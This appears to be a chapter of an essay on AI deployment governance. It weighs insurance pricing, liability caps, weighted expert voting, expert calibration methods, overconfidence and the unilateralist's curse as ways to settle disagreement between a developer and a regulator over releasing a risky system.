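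An insurer that covers a new kind of system may get conflicting advice about the risk. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, studied how such conflict affects premiums. They asked 80 people who worked for US insurers, most of them actuaries, to price cover for 1,000 homes against flood, hurricane or fire. Each severely damaged home would lead to a $100,000 claim.

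In each scenario, two risk-modelling firms estimated the annual probability of damage. Either both firms said 1%, or both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, or one confidently said 0.5% and the other confidently said 2%. Each participant saw three scenarios, covering all three hazards and all three kinds of advice. The table gives the average minimum premium for one year's cover of one home, excluding administrative costs. The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

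| Hazard | Both firms say 1% | Both firms say 0.5% to 2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

Participants charged about 25% more when the firms agreed on a range, and 30% more when the firms disagreed, than when both firms said 1%. The difference between disagreement and an agreed range wasn't significant overall, or for floods or hurricanes. For fires, participants charged less for disagreement than for an agreed range, and that difference was only just significant.

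The participants did sometimes blame the experts. In the fire scenario, all 26 who saw two firms agree on 1% thought both were competent, but only 15 of the 25 who saw the firms disagree did. The differences for floods and hurricanes were too small to be reliable. Cabantous and colleagues suggest that insurers expect agreement on house fires because they have a lot of data about them. They probably have less data about a new technology, as with hurricanes, so they may treat disagreement about its risk as normal.

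The extra charge for uncertainty may partly reflect how participants averaged the estimates. The geometric average of 0.5% and 2% is 1%, which gives an expected claim of $1,000, but the ordinary average is 1.25%, which gives $1,250. The premium for an agreed range is about 28% above $1,250, and the premium for an agreed 1% is about 28% above $1,000. Participants who used the ordinary average may therefore have added no more for uncertainty than they did for the agreed 1%.

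Either way, disagreement can raise the premium enough to stop a release. In the running example, an insurer that takes the geometric average of 0.2% and 3% would expect claims of about 7.7. If it added 28%, as participants did when the firms agreed on 1%, it would charge 9.9 and the developer would only just go ahead. If it added 67%, as they did when the firms disagreed, it would charge 12.9 and the release would stop. This is just an illustration, since the participants were pricing imaginary policies for houses, but it suggests that insurance tends to favor the side opposing release when the risk is uncertain.

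### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Insured companies have less reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance still reduces harm overall if insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh this effect. Insurers can leave part of each loss with the company, link premiums to its precautions, monitor its behaviour, or refuse claims if it breaks the terms of the policy. They can also pay for safety research.

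Trout finds that insurance can help most when companies would otherwise take too little care because they couldn't pay the damages they would owe, expect a government rescue or are too optimistic. Customers already punish companies for many product faults, so he sees more potential in insurance against catastrophic accidents that harm people who aren't customers.

He applies this to frontier AI and recommends compulsory cover for catastrophic risks from a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. He would ban pure captives, insurers owned by the company they insure. A captive that shared the developer's estimate of 0.2% would charge the developer 2 for full cover, so the premium would no longer be an independent check on that estimate.

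Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in the AI insurance market that could gain from such a law, though this doesn't make his argument wrong. He says the company didn't fund the research, which the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported.

In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue against relying on insurers. According to Trout, such critics have found that some insurers failed to control moral hazard, underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged companies to tick boxes or hide information. Both sides accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm but disagree about how often and under what conditions.

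Part of the problem is that insurers want to pay less in claims, which they can do without reducing harm. Suppose there is a 3% risk of an accident for which victims could win 1,000 in damages, and legal advice costing 1 would halve that amount. The advice would save an insurer that covers all the damages 15 in expected claims without preventing any accidents. A safeguard that halved the risk would save the insurer just as much, but might cost far more.

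Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that holding developers responsible for all the harm they cause is the most effective way to make AI safer, citing the history of cyber insurance (*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, 2025). Their companion piece, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), describes how California moved away from that approach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, which would have imposed liability on some AI companies. A year later he signed S.B. 53, which limits financial penalties and requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards.

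Trout's proposal addresses some of the critics' objections. A single insurer has no rivals to undercut, and one that covers only a few developers can study each of them closely. But the proposal deals better with judgment-proof developers than with optimistic ones. If five developers own a mutual and all put the risk at 0.2%, they may set the same premium as a captive would. The mutual provides an independent estimate only if its underwriters can overrule its owners, or if a regulator or an outside reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) helps set the price.

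### What nuclear power shows

The American nuclear industry faced the same problem in the 1950s, because a severe accident could cost more than any operator or private insurer could pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of large reactors to carry liability insurance, which insurers provided through pools in which each took a small share of every risk. The pools initially offered $60 million of cover per reactor, the government promised another $500 million, and the Act capped liability at the total of $560 million. In the same year, the government study WASH-740 estimated that a worst-case accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage.

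The cap was therefore 8% of the worst-case damage. If liability in the running example were capped at the same share, the developer would need only 80 of cover, which would cost 2.4 at a risk of 3%. The premium would stop the release only if the insurer put the risk above 12.5%. A federal agency licensed the reactors, and Congress passed the Act partly to encourage companies to build them, so nuclear premiums were never meant to determine whether a reactor was worth its risk.

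In 1975, Congress began to replace the government's promise with payments from the industry. If an accident at any reactor costs more than the operator's own insurance covers, every operator must contribute up to a fixed amount. Suppose ten developers made a similar agreement and each could pay 100. Together they could cover a harm of 1,000 caused by any one of them.

The agreement also gives the other developers a reason to watch the one that wants to release. At a risk of 3%, the nine others expect to lose 27 in total from a release that brings them nothing. They would want to inspect the system and might demand a right to block its release. American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, though they also feared stricter regulation and public anger.

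For deployment authority, the result depends on what the other developers believe and want. If they also put the risk at 0.2%, they expect to lose only 1.8 in total and may approve the release, hoping for similar treatment later. If they are competitors, they may block a safe system to protect their own sales. The nuclear industry had less of this problem because utilities in different states rarely competed.

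### What AI insurance covered in 2026

In 2026, insurers were far from offering the full cover that a release test needs. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. They found that insurers expressly covered some AI losses and excluded others. Many more losses fell under older policies that didn't mention AI, a situation they call silent exposure. For instance, if a company's AI system gives a client false legal information, its professional liability insurer may have to pay even though nobody considered AI when setting the premium.

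The specialised products tended to focus on particular problems. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, had insured against declining model performance since 2018. Armilla, which launched its cover in 2025 with backing from the Lloyd's of London market, focused on false outputs and wider AI liability. Coalition covered the response to deepfakes. By contrast, the insurance-data company Verisk had published standard clauses that insurers could use to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and the insurer W. R. Berkley had filed its own exclusion. Leung and colleagues relied on insurers' public statements about their cover, which may differ from what the insurers would pay on a claim.

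Insurers were increasingly excluding AI-related damage from corporate policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report in the technology publication The Information that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for these exclusions. CSIS argues that many businesses effectively can't do what they can't insure, so insurers were already regulating AI by withdrawing cover. The exclusions mostly affect companies that use AI. If no law requires developers to insure against catastrophes, a developer can still release a model that its customers' insurers won't cover.

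The market was also growing. A post on the Institute for Law & AI's blog, written by an employee of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, describes many start-ups helping insurers price AI risk. The post leaves open whether these start-ups will spread good safety practices or mainly protect their customers from lawsuits.

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) think insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover for AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, by 2030 if they share data and agree on standards. The group, which includes staff from insurers and AI developers, found that insurers carried most of this risk through policies that neither explicitly covered nor excluded it. In one survey, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one in five businesses said they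 had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

The largest obstacle is that a single fault could affect many customers at once. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supplied the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments. Suppose an insurer covers 100 businesses, each with a 3% chance of losing 10. The expected total loss is 30 whether or not the losses are linked. If they are independent, the total will almost never exceed 100, but if all the businesses depend on one faulty model, there is a 3% chance of losing 1,000. The insurer needs far more capital in the second case and has to charge for it.

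An insurer may therefore refuse cover even if it thinks harm is very unlikely. Suppose it estimates a 0.5% chance of a claim for 1,000. Full cover should then cost 5, but the insurer couldn't survive paying the claim. If cover is compulsory and nobody else offers it, the system can't be released, even if every party's risk estimate is below the threshold. A refusal is much less informative than a high premium, because it may reflect the insurer's finances rather than the system's safety.

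For the most extreme AI risks, such as biological attacks or humans losing control of a system, Trout and colleagues suggest a dedicated mutual for developers, catastrophe bonds that pass losses to investors, special liability rules and government support. If a government agrees to pay the largest losses, it must decide what to charge for the guarantee. In the running example, guaranteeing the last 900 would cost the developer 1.8 at a risk estimate of 0.2%, and the release would go ahead, but at 3% it would cost 27 and the release would stop. A public official would then have to settle the disagreement between the two estimates, which the insurance market was supposed to do.

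## Should authority follow confidence?

An official who has to choose between a developer's risk estimate of 0.2% and a regulator's 3% could ask which of them has judged risk better in the past. Under this proposal, a party with a better record would get more influence, regardless of how confident it sounds, how much it stands to gain, or whether it is public or private. A regulator that kept blocking harmless systems would lose influence, and so would a developer that kept releasing harmful ones.

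The proposal is most persuasive when the records are clear. Suppose the developer's verdicts on past systems were right 90% of the time, the regulator's were right 60% of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated. The two would disagree on 42 of every 100 systems. The developer would be right on 36 of those and the regulator on 6, so an official who always sided with the developer would be right in 86% of the disputes.

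### The best weights for a yes-or-no judgment

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied how a group should choose between two options when its members want the same thing but differ in ability. One of their examples is a firm run by the heads of its production, marketing and personnel departments. The best rule is a weighted vote, in which a member who is right with probability *p* gets a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, proved the same result, which engineers working on pattern recognition already knew.

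The weights come from Bayes' rule. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A judge who is right 90% of the time says "safe" nine times as often about a safe system as about an unsafe one, so that verdict multiplies the odds of safety by 9. A judge who is right 60% of the time changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5. If the better judge says "safe" and three of the weaker ones say "unsafe", the odds of safety are 9/1.5³, or about 2.7 to 1.

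Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. The better judge has a weight of 2.20 and the other three have 0.41 each, or 1.22 together, so the better judge wins. Six weaker judges would be needed to outvote the better one.

Weaker judges can still improve a group's decisions. Shapley and Grofman consider a group of two members who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the best members alone. A weighted vote can raise this to 92.7% by following the two best members when they agree and letting the other three break the tie when they don't.

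With only two parties, the larger weight always wins, so the rule gives the whole decision to the more reliable party, even if it is right 61% of the time and the other 60%. A third party can change this. If the developer is right 70% of the time, the regulator 60% and an outside tester 55%, the developer should decide alone. If the tester improves to 65%, a simple majority of the three is right about 72% of the time, which is better than the developer alone. Whether the developer should have sole authority therefore depends on how reliable the other parties are, as well as on its own record.

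### What the rule takes for granted

The formula assumes that each party's true reliability is known. Berend and Sapir, in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*, call this assumption very restrictive and often far from fulfilled. Estimating reliability from a short record can mislead. If one party is right 70% of the time and another 60%, the less reliable party will have the better record over 20 cases about one time in five.

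Records of releases are also incomplete in a way that makes cautious parties look more reliable than they are. People usually find out when a developer releases a harmful system, but nobody sees what would have happened when a regulator blocks a harmless one, so the regulator's mistake goes unrecorded. Shapley and Grofman mention other ways to estimate reliability, such as asking experts to rate one another or counting how often a member agrees with the majority, though the second method works only if the majority is usually right.

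The judges' errors must also be independent. If three judges who are each right 60% of the time all rely on the same test report and always agree, their combined weight should be 0.41, not 1.22. Shapley and Grofman suggest treating such a bloc as one voter. A regulator, an insurer and an outside tester who all work from the developer's own test results may be close to a bloc, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

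Dependence can even make agreement a bad sign. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, one of three judges is certain to be wrong, perhaps after being deceived or bribed, but nobody knows which one. If the other two are each right 90% of the time, a two-to-one verdict is usually correct, but a unanimous verdict must be wrong.

The simple version of the rule treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad and both answers as equally likely at the start. Neither is true in the running example. Release is worthwhile only if the odds that the system is harmless are better than 99 to 1. If the starting risk is 3%, those odds start at about 32 to 1, so the judges' advice must multiply them by at least 3.1 to justify release.

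Suppose each judge is as good at recognising harmful systems as harmless ones. The judge who is right 90% of the time can then justify release alone, because a verdict of "harmless" multiplies the odds that the system is harmless by 9. If three judges who are right 60% of the time object, the factor drops to 2.7, the risk is about 1.1%, and the system should stay off the market. The same three judges were outvoted when both kinds of mistake were equally bad. Their votes carry the same weight here, but they now block release because it requires stronger evidence.

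*Are qualified majority rules special?* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) works out how large a majority a group should require when it starts with a bias towards the status quo. If every judge in the running example were right 60% of the time, release would need at least three more votes in favour than against.

Finally, the members must share a goal. Shapley and Grofman say that their models don't apply when people's preferences differ too much for them to agree on criteria for choosing. A developer that would bear only 100 of a harm of 1,000 may judge the facts very well and still recommend a release that is bad for everyone else. Its record of recommendations would then understate its knowledge, and giving it authority because of its knowledge would ignore its bias.

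### Handing over the decision or pooling the estimates

A developer with full authority and a risk estimate of 0.2% will release the system whether the regulator puts the risk at 3% or at 30%. Pooling combines the estimates into one number and so takes that difference into account, but the result depends on the formula used.

A linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities. With equal weights, it gives 1.6%, as before, which blocks the release. A log-odds pool converts each probability *p* into log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), takes the weighted average, and converts the result back into a probability. With equal weights, it gives 0.78%, which allows the release. The developer needs only about 41% of the weight for the release to be allowed under the log-odds pool, compared with 71% under the linear pool. If the developer's weight is between those two figures, whoever chooses the formula decides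 whether the system is released.

The formulas suit different kinds of disagreement. If only one party has the right picture of the system, and an official thinks each is equally likely to be that party, the chance of harm is exactly the linear average of their estimates. The log-odds pool makes more sense if each estimate is a noisy reading of the same evidence, so that the truth probably lies between them.

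The linear pool's result also depends on whether the official averages the estimates before or after updating on new evidence. The warning sign described earlier raises the developer's estimate to about 17% and the regulator's to about 76%. The linear pool gives 62% if the official averages first, and 46% if the official updates first and then averages with equal weights. The log-odds pool gives 44% in either order.

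That difference arises because the warning should change how much weight each party gets. The regulator thought a warning was more than three times as likely as the developer did, so the warning is evidence that the regulator's view is right. An official who began with equal trust in both should now give the regulator 77% of the weight. Averaging the updated estimates with that weight gives 62% again. The linear pool is therefore consistent if its weights are adjusted for how well each party predicts events, as the proposal recommends.

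In the hard case, when both parties have read the same file, their disagreement looks more like a conflict between two interpretations of the evidence than random error in two estimates. That favours the linear pool, which, with equal weights, would block the release. The choice of formula is still a matter of judgment, and the parties should settle it before they know each other's estimates. Pooling also gives each party a reason to exaggerate, because reporting a more extreme estimate moves the average further.

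### Why a precise estimate is a poor title to authority

Suppose a developer puts the risk between 0.1% and 0.4%, and a regulator says it could be almost anything up to 30%. The regulator's wide range can be a good reason to give it some authority over when the release happens, even though the developer may seem to know more and therefore to be the better party to decide.

Suppose the regulator's 3% estimate is the average of a 90% chance that the risk is 0.2%, as the developer says, and a 10% chance that it is 28.2% (0.18% + 2.82% = 3%). If the regulator must decide today, it blocks the release because 3% is above the threshold. It would do the same if it were certain that the risk was exactly 3%. When no more evidence is coming, the width of the range doesn't matter to a party that cares only about the average result.

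The width of the regulator's uncertainty matters when more evidence is available. Suppose the regulator sees a 90% chance that the risk is 0.2% and a 10% chance that it is 28.2%, and a test can reveal which is correct. The regulator would allow a release worth 8 if the test showed the lower risk, and otherwise block it, with nothing gained or lost. By the regulator's estimate, the test is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, compared with zero for refusing today.

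The developer sees no value in the test because it is sure the result will be 0.2%. It would release the system today for an expected gain of 8, and it sees any delay as waste. Giving authority to the more precise party would mean giving it to the party with the least reason to look for its own mistakes.

A real test can miss some high-risk systems. If this one missed one in ten, its value would fall from 7.2 to about 4.5. If it missed more than about 26%, a pass would leave the risk above 1%, and the regulator would refuse whatever the result. The value of waiting also depends on how much the delay reduces the benefit. If each month reduced it by 1, the regulator would rather wait up to eight months for a perfect test than refuse outright.

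A wide estimate therefore supports a power to delay, provided that a specific test could change the decision and the delay has an end date. It is a weaker reason for a permanent veto. A regulator that cites its uncertainty but has no idea how to reduce it can rely only on its average estimate.

### Pairs who share their confidence

In psychology experiments, people who disagree can often improve their decisions by telling each other how sure they are. In *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010), pairs of people saw two very brief displays, one of which contained a patch with slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person had to say which display had the patch. If the two disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint answer.

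Bahrami and colleagues measured sensitivity, meaning how sharply a person's answers improved as the difference in contrast grew. They compared the pairs' results with several models of what two people might communicate. In the model that fitted best, each person conveys only confidence, and a pair with individual sensitivities *s*₁ and *s*₂ can reach a joint sensitivity of

(*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2.

Two equally sensitive people can therefore do about 41% better than either alone. If one is less than about 41% as sensitive as the other, the formula predicts the pair will do worse than its better member. This happens because a person's confidence reflects how strong the evidence looks relative to the noise in their own perception. Someone with poor eyesight can be confident on a given trial, and the pair gives that confidence more weight than it deserves.

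The results followed this pattern. In the first experiment, 15 pairs whose members had fairly similar sensitivity did better than their better members alone. In the second, Bahrami and colleagues secretly added visual noise to the display of one or both members. Pairs with equal noise still gained from talking, but pairs with unequal noise did no better than their better member, and most of those below the 40% limit did worse.

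Two further experiments separated communication from feedback. In one, 14 pairs who could share only their choices lost the advantage, even though they learned the right answer after each trial. In the other, 11 different pairs could talk and kept the advantage without ever learning the right answer. This suggests that a record of past success, which is all a weighted vote uses, is a poor substitute for knowing how sure somebody is about the present case.

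The 40% limit suggests that a developer and a regulator should be wary of compromising when one understands the system far better than the other. But the pairs in these experiments had no conflict of interest and made many quick judgments of the same kind. The people with extra noise also didn't know about it, whereas a regulator that knows its tests are weak can give its own impressions less weight.

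### When the more confident person is wrong

Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, tested whether following the more confident person works without discussion. Students answered questions alone and rated their confidence, and Koriat then paired them on paper. He adjusted the ratings so that nobody dominated just by being confident about everything, then took the more confident member's answer to each question.

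In the first study, 19 such pairs did a version of the contrast task. The better members were right 67.8% of the time, and the more confident answers 69.9%. Adding a third person to each pair and following the most confident of the three raised this to 71.9%. Koriat found a similar advantage when 60 students compared the areas and populations of European countries.

He then turned to tasks that included questions most people get wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for both kinds of task.

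| Task | Better member | More confident answers | Less confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting the contrast | 67.8 | 69.9 | 64.9 |
| Larger country by area | 78.4 | 81.4 | 74.9 |
| Longer line, most people right | 81.6 | 85.0 | 77.1 |
| Longer line, most people wrong | 25.0 | 17.1 | 34.2 |
| Larger shape, most people right | 83.3 | 86.7 | 81.3 |
| Larger shape, most people wrong | 28.1 | 22.5 | 29.7 |
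| General knowledge, most people right | 80.6 | 85.6 | 74.7 |
| General knowledge, most people wrong | 23.1 | 19.2 | 26.5 |

On misleading questions, the less confident answers were the best choice and the more confident ones were the worst. The drop from 23.1% to 19.2% for general knowledge was not statistically reliable, but the drop for lines and shapes together was. Koriat proposes that people base their confidence on how consistently the considerations that come to mind favour one answer. Because people draw on much the same considerations, confidence reflects how popular an answer is. For example, someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia is likely to be more confident than someone who correctly says Canberra. *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015) developed this account further.

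For lines and shapes together, following the more confident member gained about 3.4 percentage points on ordinary questions and lost about 6.7 on misleading ones. Assuming all mistakes are equally costly, the strategy therefore helps overall unless more than about a third of the questions are misleading. Mistakes are not equally costly in the running example. An unfamiliar system might do harm because it fails in a way that most engineers consider impossible. The most confident engineers would then be the most likely to be wrong, and the mistake would cost 1,000.

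Nobody has a dependable way of spotting misleading questions in advance. Ralph Hertwig, commenting on Koriat's results in The Psychologist, asked whether any cues could identify them. Litvinova, Herzog and Hertwig (2016) studied people who judged the same question more than once, and concluded that someone unsure of the environment is safer averaging the judgments than following the most confident one. Their result concerns one person's repeated answers, but the advice seems even more relevant to two organisations facing a new kind of product, because a shared mistake would do more harm.

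### Testing the experts before trusting them

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method that weights experts by their test results instead of how confident they feel. Organisations have used it to assess risks from nuclear accidents, volcanoes and contaminated food. Experts first answer calibration questions from their field whose answers are known or soon will be. For each question, they typically give a middle estimate and a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

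The method scores each expert on statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly as this one did. An expert whose 90% ranges miss the truth on four of ten questions scores low, because a well-calibrated expert would miss four or more only about 1.3% of the time. Informativeness rewards narrow ranges. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and can exclude experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff. The analyst then combines the experts' answers to the real question in a linear pool with those weights.

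This protects against false precision, because a narrow range gets little credit if it keeps missing the true value. The protection is needed. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) found that about three-quarters of the 530 experts they reviewed failed a standard test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level.

A fair test of the method must use questions that were not used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies carried out between 2006 and 2015. They used 80% of each study's calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to test them, and repeated this for every possible split. The weighted combination scored better overall than an equal-weight average in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally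 good, a result like that would occur about one time in a thousand.

By 2020, Cooke and colleagues had 49 studies, and the weighted combination did better than equal weights in 42 of them. Its advantage came from narrower ranges, but its statistical accuracy on the new questions averaged 0.43, lower than the 0.54 for equal weights. That tradeoff may be good for someone who wants a useful forecast, but it is less attractive for a hazardous release, where a slightly too narrow range might leave out the risk that matters most.

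Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, questioned whether the method gives experts a reason to report honestly and whether it works on questions outside the original set. According to Colson and Cooke, the weighted combination did better in 9 of the 14 studies he looked at, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, extended this kind of test to 40 studies and, by the same account, found no significant difference. Cooke (2008) replied that performance on new questions was the most important issue Clemen had raised.

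Part of the dispute concerns how to test the weighted combination. Clemen, and Lin and Cheng, removed one question at a time, set the experts' weights using the remaining questions, and checked the combination's prediction for the missing one. Colson and Cooke argue that this is unfair to the weighted combination. Suppose one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of heads, another says 20%, and the tosses come out evenly. The experts deserve equal weight, so the combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, and the combination then gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%. The objection is sound, but Cooke invented the method and helped write both of the favourable reviews, so independent tests would be stronger evidence.

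Another objection is that small samples make the weights unstable. *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts* (Winkler and Clemen, 1992) reports that averages weighted by accuracy tend to do poorly in practice, partly for this reason. In a study of ice sheets reviewed by Cooke and colleagues, with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one split of the questions. For seven of them, the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which 13 questions were used to set it.

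The experts seem to differ in skill, even if the weights are unstable. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times, creating imaginary experts whose scores could differ only by luck. In 42 of the 49 studies, the real experts' average statistical accuracy was higher than in the typical shuffled panel. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck alone might explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

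The method pools estimates, but when one expert gets all the weight, the effect is the same as handing that expert the decision. The method's advantage over equal weights was largest in those cases. This lends some support to giving authority to a party that has clearly outperformed the others on a suitable test.

A developer's analysts and a regulator's analysts could take such a test before a dispute arises. They might estimate how many serious faults an audit will find in a system already in use, or how often users will bypass a safeguard. Their scores could determine how much weight each side gets in a dispute.

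Relying on a single round of questions would be risky. If changing three of 16 questions can move an expert's weight from zero to 100%, it could also move deployment authority from the regulator to the developer. The questions also have to resemble the one in dispute, because good answers about common faults are only weak evidence of skill in judging a harm that has never happened.

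## What goes wrong when confidence is mistaken?

An official who relies on a short record or a badly chosen test may overestimate a party's reliability. Suppose three parties judge whether systems are safe. Two are right 80% of the time, the third is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the weights of their votes match these figures, the two better judges win whenever they agree, and the third breaks the tie when they don't. The group is then right 83% of the time (0.64 + 0.32 × 0.6).

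Now suppose the official mistakenly believes the third party is right 95% of the time. Under the log-odds formula for a weighted vote, its weight rises from 0.41 to 2.94. The other two parties have a combined weight of 2.77, so the third party decides every case, and the group is right only 60% of the time.

The official could rate the third party's reliability as high as 94% without changing any decision, because the other two would still outvote it. Just above that figure, the third party can overrule the other two, and the group's error rate jumps from 17% to 40%. When that happens, the official thinks the third party has a 54% chance of being right, but the true chance is about 9%.

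Underrating a good judge does less harm here. If the third party were right 95% of the time but the official treated it as a 60% judge, the group would be right 94.4% of the time instead of 95%. An official who doubts an impressive record therefore loses little accuracy by giving it less weight, provided the other judges are good. If the other two were right only 60% of the time, underrating the third party in the same way would cut the group's accuracy from 95% to about 82%.

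The stakes in the running example make overstating a judge's reliability more harmful. Suppose the risk starts at 3% and a judge calls the system harmless. An official who believes the judge is right 90% of the time calculates a risk of about 0.34% and expects release to bring a net gain of 6.6. If the judge is really right only 60% of the time, the risk is about 2%, and release has an expected net loss of 10.

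### How overconfident parties get chosen

An official who looks for the most confident party will tend to find one that overrates its own reliability. Mistakes about reliability therefore matter more than they would if they were spread randomly among the parties.

Suppose one party is right 80% of the time and knows it. Four others are right 60% of the time, and each has a 25% chance of mistakenly believing it is right 90% of the time. There is a 68% chance that at least one of the four is this overconfident, so an official who picks whoever claims the highest reliability will usually choose a worse judge, and will be right in about 66% of cases instead of 80%. Inviting more parties to apply makes this worse, because each of them might also be overconfident.

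The same thing happens inside a single organisation. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, showed that rational people with different priors tend to be too optimistic about their own plans. Someone who picks the action they think most likely to succeed is more likely to have overestimated its chances than underestimated them.

A developer might have five designs for a system, each with a true risk of 2%. For each design, the developer's estimate is equally likely to be 0.5%, 2% or 8%, so it is as likely to be four times too high as four times too low. The developer releases the design with the lowest estimate. In 87% of cases that estimate is 0.5%, and the developer sincerely reports a risk that is a quarter of the true figure. A developer that knew how noisy its estimates were would correct for this, but one that trusts its own prior would not.

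Van den Steen also found that this mechanism leads people to credit their successes to their own choices and blame their failures on outside causes. An overconfident developer is therefore less likely to learn from an accident. It may sincerely blame a careless customer or bad luck and keep its old risk estimate for the next release.

More evidence doesn't always help. *Overconfidence by Bayesian-Rational Agents* (Van den Steen, 2011) considers people who misjudge how precise their information is. They give too much weight to the information they overrate and too little to the information they underrate, so they overestimate the precision of the combined estimate.

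Suppose two tests each have an average squared error of 2, but a developer thinks the first has an error of 1 and the second an error of 3. These two mistakes cancel out on average, but the developer gives the first test three times the weight of the second and calculates a combined error of 0.75. The true figure is 1.25, which is worse than the 1 it would get from equal weights. Van den Steen found that this overestimation of precision tends to grow as people get more data. A developer with many test results may therefore deserve more trust than one with few, but less than it thinks.

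Other companies' records can mislead too. In *Investment strategy and selection bias*, Jehiel (2018) studied investors who judge a project by earlier projects that gave the same signal. These investors see only the projects that somebody carried out, so they invest too much.

Suppose systems with a certain middling test result carry a 3% risk of harm, but other developers release them only after a separate review that cuts the risk to 0.5%. A new developer whose system gets the same result sees that few of the released systems have done harm, estimates its own system's risk at 0.5%, and skips the review. The estimate fits all the data the developer has, but the unreviewed system has a 3% risk.

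### When any one party can release

Often no official chooses whose judgment to follow, because several developers can each build much the same system and release it without the others' consent. The most optimistic developer then in effect decides for everyone.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed this problem. If each of *N* parties has a probability *p* of misjudging a harmful system as safe, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is

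1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With five parties and a 10% chance of error for each, the chance of release is 41%.

The curse can arise even when no party is selfish or careless. In the model, all the parties want what is best for everyone, and they are as likely to underestimate a project's value as to overestimate it. The curse occurs because the highest of their estimates decides whether the project goes ahead, and that estimate tends to be too high. Bidders at auctions face a similar problem, the winner's curse, because the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

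In 1859, a landowner named Thomas Austin had a dozen or two European rabbits sent to Australia. He reportedly said that "a few rabbits could do little harm." Many other people could have introduced rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

A party that understands the curse can allow for it by treating the others' restraint as evidence of risk. Suppose that in the running example each of five developers is right 90% of the time, for safe and harmful systems alike, and that the probability of harm before anyone's judgment is counted is 3%. One developer judges the system safe, and the other four judge it harmful. The odds that it is harmful are then 3/97 × 9⁴/9, or about 23 to 1, so the first developer should put the risk at about 96%. This assumes that the other four examined the system and held back because of the danger. If they held back because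 they saw no profit in it, their restraint is much weaker evidence of harm.

A party that can't find out what the others think can still set a stricter standard for itself. In one version of the model, both a project's true value and each party's error have an average of zero and a typical size of 1. A party acting alone should go ahead if its estimate is above zero. With two parties the best threshold is 0.54, and with four it is 1. To apply these thresholds, each party must know roughly how many others there are and trust them to use the same threshold, which competing companies might not do.

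Bostrom and colleagues also suggest simpler remedies that don't require anyone to change their beliefs. They note that even letting the tallest person decide would lift the curse, since one person's errors are no more likely to favour action than inaction. In the example with five developers, giving the decision to just one of them cuts the chance of a harmful release from 41% to 10%, and a majority vote cuts it to 0.9%.

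A vote among only the companies that can build a dangerous system might give a skewed result, since it would leave out anyone who stayed away from the field because of the danger. National law doesn't fully solve the problem either. If each country lets its own regulator decide, the regulators are in the same position as the five developers, and the system appears first in the country whose regulator is most optimistic.

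Voluntary restraint has worked at least once. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until attendees at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines in February 1975. But the microbiologists could identify one another and had a shared professional reputation to protect, so restraint was easier for them than it would be for rival companies in different countries.

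### When every party can refuse

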